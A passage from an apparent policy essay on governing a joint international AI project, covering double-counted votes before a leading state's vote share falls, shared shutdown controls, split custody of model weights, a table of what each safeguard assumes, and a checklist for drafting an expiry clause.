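A better safeguard is to count votes twice. In the year before each step, any decision that would bind members afterwards would have to pass under both the present shares and the next ones. Before the drop from 52% to 40%, the leader would need just over 10 percentage points of support from other members to approve a long contract, though it could still decide daily business alone. The leader might make such decisions two years before the step instead, so the rule should also cover any commitment above a certain length, whenever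 the leader makes it.

### Votes and machines

The most serious objection is that a state can ignore a vote if the data centres are on its soil. Forethought proposes shared shutdown switches and divided model weights to address this.

Aarne and Petrie describe a related idea in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding an operating licence. They do not expect states to use this veto regularly. It would mainly give states that are behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. The leader could escape the veto over time by making ordinary chips again, but the others would know in advance and could react.

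The table sets out what these and the other safeguards depend on.

| Safeguard | What it assumes | Does it exist today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra consent for irreversible decisions | Members can identify them in time, and the leader obeys the result | Intelsat had a version for key decisions, but no joint AI project has one |
| Shared shutdown controls | The controls work against the state that guards the building, and it has few other chips | Only as proposals |
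| Split custody of model weights | Nobody has a complete copy, and a data centre can run the model without exposing it to the host | Splitting a key among several holders is routine, but protecting a model in use from a hostile host government is not |
| A default that favours expiry | The leader stays, and staff can apply the new shares without its help | The EU's old voting weights lapsed this way, but no joint AI project has such a rule |

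Split custody protects a model least while it is running. A thief cannot use a stored model without the key, but a model has to be unlocked to run, and a project that sells AI services would run its models all day. Shutdown controls would still help then, provided the host had not already copied the weights to other machines.

The declining vote still has some value despite these limits. A leader that obeys the rules in ordinary times loses votes over budgets, staff and releases as its share falls. If it seized the data centres, it would also lose foreign chips, engineers and customers. The schedule can restrain a leader that values those things, but probably not one that believes it no longer needs them.

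### A checklist for an expiry clause

The third and sixth questions deserve the most attention, since a bad answer to either can leave the privilege in place indefinitely.

1. Does each cut take the leader below a threshold that matters, or only lower a number?
2. Who receives the freed votes, and could any of them gain a veto?
3. Does each step happen without the leader's consent?
4. Who appoints the certifier, what evidence can it demand, and what happens if it cannot decide?
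5. Can a dispute over a milestone delay a step beyond a fixed date?
6. What rules apply the day after a missed deadline, and who would prefer them to a new agreement?
7. How many votes can postpone or cancel the schedule, and could the leader and its closest allies supply them?
8. Which decisions can the leader make permanent before its votes fall, and whose consent does it need?
9. What limits long contracts and appointments in the months before a step?
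10. Who can physically run, copy or shut down the models at each stage?
11. Would the leader still gain more by staying than by leaving at the last step, even if its lead had grown?
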